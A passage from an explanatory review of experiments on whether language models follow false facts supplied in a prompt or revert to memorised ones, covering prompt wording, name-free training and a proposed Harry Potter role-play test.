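When the prompt merely quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer after the words "You said", the model still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time across all 450 questions. After a real exchange, the rate was 84.0%. A user who wants an unusual Harry Potter may therefore do better to supply the profile at the start of a chat than to correct him after he has called himself a Gryffindor, although this experiment did not test role-play.

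To test whether instructions change which source the models use, Jeripity Venkata gave them 100 of the questions with the false sentence and told them to answer only from that document. The models followed this instruction almost every time, and at least 91% of the time in every popularity group. He then told them to use their own knowledge instead, and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%.

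GPT-5.5 resisted the prompt far better than GPT-5.2 did with plausible passages, but the two results do not measure progress between versions because the tests differed. A bare sentence with a warning attached is much easier to dismiss than a realistic passage about a disputed question. Differences in the test material could also explain why the newer study found almost perfect obedience to the document, while GPT-5.2 had lost 31 points. The newer study's false sentences were short and mostly believable, while the passages that lowered GPT-5.2's score were absurd.

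The results support the second and third predictions for questions like these, which are mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. The study did not test the first prediction, because every false text was a single confident sentence. The claim that quality decides the outcome therefore still depends on the older experiments with swapped names and fluent passages.

### The wording of the question

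Fouilhé and colleagues showed that any single percentage can easily change with the details of the test. They gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Then they changed the details one at a time.

Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt continued in a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred the memorised capital 95.0% of the time. An unfinished sentence without "Of course" still raised the figure to 71.0%. The 95-point difference between the first two formats exceeds the 80 points that the paper's abstract gives as the largest effect of wording.

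The model, the false sentence and the memorised facts were the same throughout, so a percentage for how often a model follows its prompt is incomplete without the prompt itself. Role-play adds to the difficulty because other characters may phrase questions in ways that suggest the canonical answer. For example, a character might say "You must be proud to wear the lion" instead of asking "Which house are you in?"

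How often the models gave the memorised answer also depended on the kind of fact. With the plain format, they gave it on average for 58% of questions about official languages, 30% of those about capitals, 18% of those about a book's author and 7% of those about the headquarters and founders of companies. Some of the low figures reflect facts that the smaller models had never memorised.

Larger models generally gave more memorised answers (the rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53). The training that turns a model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 family.

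By contrast, replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models give the answer supplied in the prompt more often. The share of such answers rose by 1 to 57 points, typically by 19. In an eight-billion-weight version of Qwen3, it rose from 39% to 97%. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues found with fluent passages.

Lengthening the prompt does not reliably make a model give the answer the prompt supplies. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of giving the supplied answer from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by up to 39 percentage points in other model families. Repeating the false sentence was more reliable, at least in Pythia, where one extra copy brought the rate to between 85% and 97% at every model size.

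Following the prompt is not always a sign of understanding it, as one control shows. The researchers changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is *not* London" and compared the probabilities of the two cities. The smallest Pythia model still preferred the city in the prompt 97% of the time, practically the same as without "not". The largest preferred it 51% of the time without "not" and 9% with it. The small model was apparently repeating a city it had just read. A test with characters could include a line such as "Harry is not in Ravenclaw" to check for the same repetition.

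These experiments gave the models raw text and let them write at most ten tokens, without the chat format or step-by-step reasoning that many of the models were designed for, so the percentages are unlikely to match the same models' behaviour in a chat application. The sensitivity to wording is the more important finding, and nothing in the set-up suggests that it is limited to capital cities.

### Training a model without names

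All the tests so far change the prompt and leave the model's memory as it is. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues instead changed what the model could memorise. They trained pairs of models with the same design on the same amount of text, one on the original and the other on a version in which software had replaced the names.

The software replaced each person's name with a label such as "PERSON467" and gave places, organisations and titles of works their own labels, but left dates and numbers unchanged. A name kept the same label throughout a document, and the labels were reassigned for the next one, much as in the 2015 reading tests. The figure of 10 to 13% for missed names comes from a manual check of 50 documents. At test time, the researchers ran the question and any supplied text through the same software, then restored the names in the answer.

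The models were small, with 135 million to 3 billion weights, and the researchers trained each one further on examples from most of the tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for a pair with 1.7 billion weights.

| Test | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no supplied text (average of two tests) | 34.1 | 2.9 |
| Answering from a passage (SQuAD) | 55.9 | 59.8 |
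| Answering search questions from a passage (Natural Questions) | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Checking a claim against evidence (FEVER) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| Spotting answers the text does not support (HaluBench) | 64.3 | 74.7 |
| Everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 34.6 | 39.6 |

The first row shows that most of the facts these tests cover depend on names. Although the software missed some names, the new model could answer almost nothing from memory. Replacing the same proportion of words at random lowered the closed-book score only to 28.7, so damaged training text alone does not explain the loss.

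The other rows show that a model can use supplied text well without memorising facts about the people in it. The gains were larger when a search program supplied the passages. In a pair of models trained on more text, the score on Natural Questions rose from 35.7 to 44.9. The new model also declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11%.

As a causal test, this has an advantage over comparing famous subjects with obscure ones because the researchers controlled the models' memory themselves. Famous and obscure subjects differ in many ways besides how well a model remembers them. But the ordinary models were tested on natural text and the new ones on text with labels, which could make a question easier. For example, if the question asks for a person and only one label in the passage begins with "PERSON", the answer is obvious.

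The researchers also tested the new models on text with the names left in. Accuracy on checking claims fell from 93.8 to 89.6, while most other scores changed little. These results are hard to reconcile with the main experiments, where the new models scored between 61 and 80 on HaluBench, compared with about 55 in both versions of this test. This makes it unclear how much of their advantage would remain on ordinary text.

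The gains also probably do not come simply from having less memory to interfere, since most of the improvement appeared in a model that kept most of its memory. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text with labels, its average on questions with supplied text rose from 43.1 to 46.8, while its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. Training without names from the start raised the average to 48.1.

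Replacing half the names from the start lowered the closed-book score much further, to 20.9, but raised the average with supplied text only to 44.5. Practice at reading unfamiliar labels may teach a model to take its answers from the prompt, regardless of what it remembers. That would fit the 2021 result, in which training on altered passages nearly eliminated reversion. The gain on common-sense questions also suggests a cause other than reduced interference, since many of those questions contain no names.

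No experiment in the paper directly tests what happens when a fact in the prompt contradicts a memorised one. The closest experiment adds irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence. The ordinary model's score fell from 91.2 to 78.5, while the new model's fell somewhat less, from 92.0 to 82.6. The scores do not measure how many of the ordinary model's extra mistakes were memorised facts.

### From real-world facts to fictional characters

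None of these experiments changes a fact about a famous fictional character. They use capitals, film directors, medallists and the moons of Mars. The closest evidence from fiction, which is much weaker, is the model that restored Voldemort's name in a summary and the one that may have followed Scrooge's reputation instead of his change of heart. The studies of real-world facts are a good guide to what can make a model revert to canon, but not to how often it would.

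A model should be more likely to revert to canonical facts in role-play than in a test with one false sentence, for three reasons. The canonical facts around an altered line may prompt recall, much as the Washington Monument did in the passage about London. Harry is also far more famous than most subjects in PopQA, and a long chat gives the model many chances to state the canonical fact and then repeat it.

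Role-play prompts also rarely tell the model to use only the profile. The user may want Harry's house to come from the profile and his manner of speaking from the novels. This is harder than a task whose instructions name a single source, because the model has to work out which source to use for each part of its reply.

Other features should make a model less likely to revert when the prompt changes Harry's house than when it changes the capital of Poland. Putting Harry in Ravenclaw is neither absurd nor a false claim about the world. Readers have also written many alternative versions of popular novels, so the model's training data probably includes familiar characters with changed histories. The existing results are not enough to tell which of these influences is stronger.

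A direct test could combine the four-version design with the different tasks. The researcher would first confirm that the model knows Harry's house, then supply the Ravenclaw profile and ask three questions in separate chats:

- Which house are you in?
- Which house is Harry in, in J. K. Rowling's novels?
- How does this profile differ from the novels?

The right answer to the first question is "Ravenclaw" and to the second "Gryffindor", while the third needs both. A model that always copies the profile would fail the second question, and one that always answers from memory would fail the first. Asking the first question again under a pseudonym would show how much the name contributes to any tendency to revert to the memorised answer. The researcher should also vary the wording and compare a profile given at the start of the chat with one given after Harry has already named his house.
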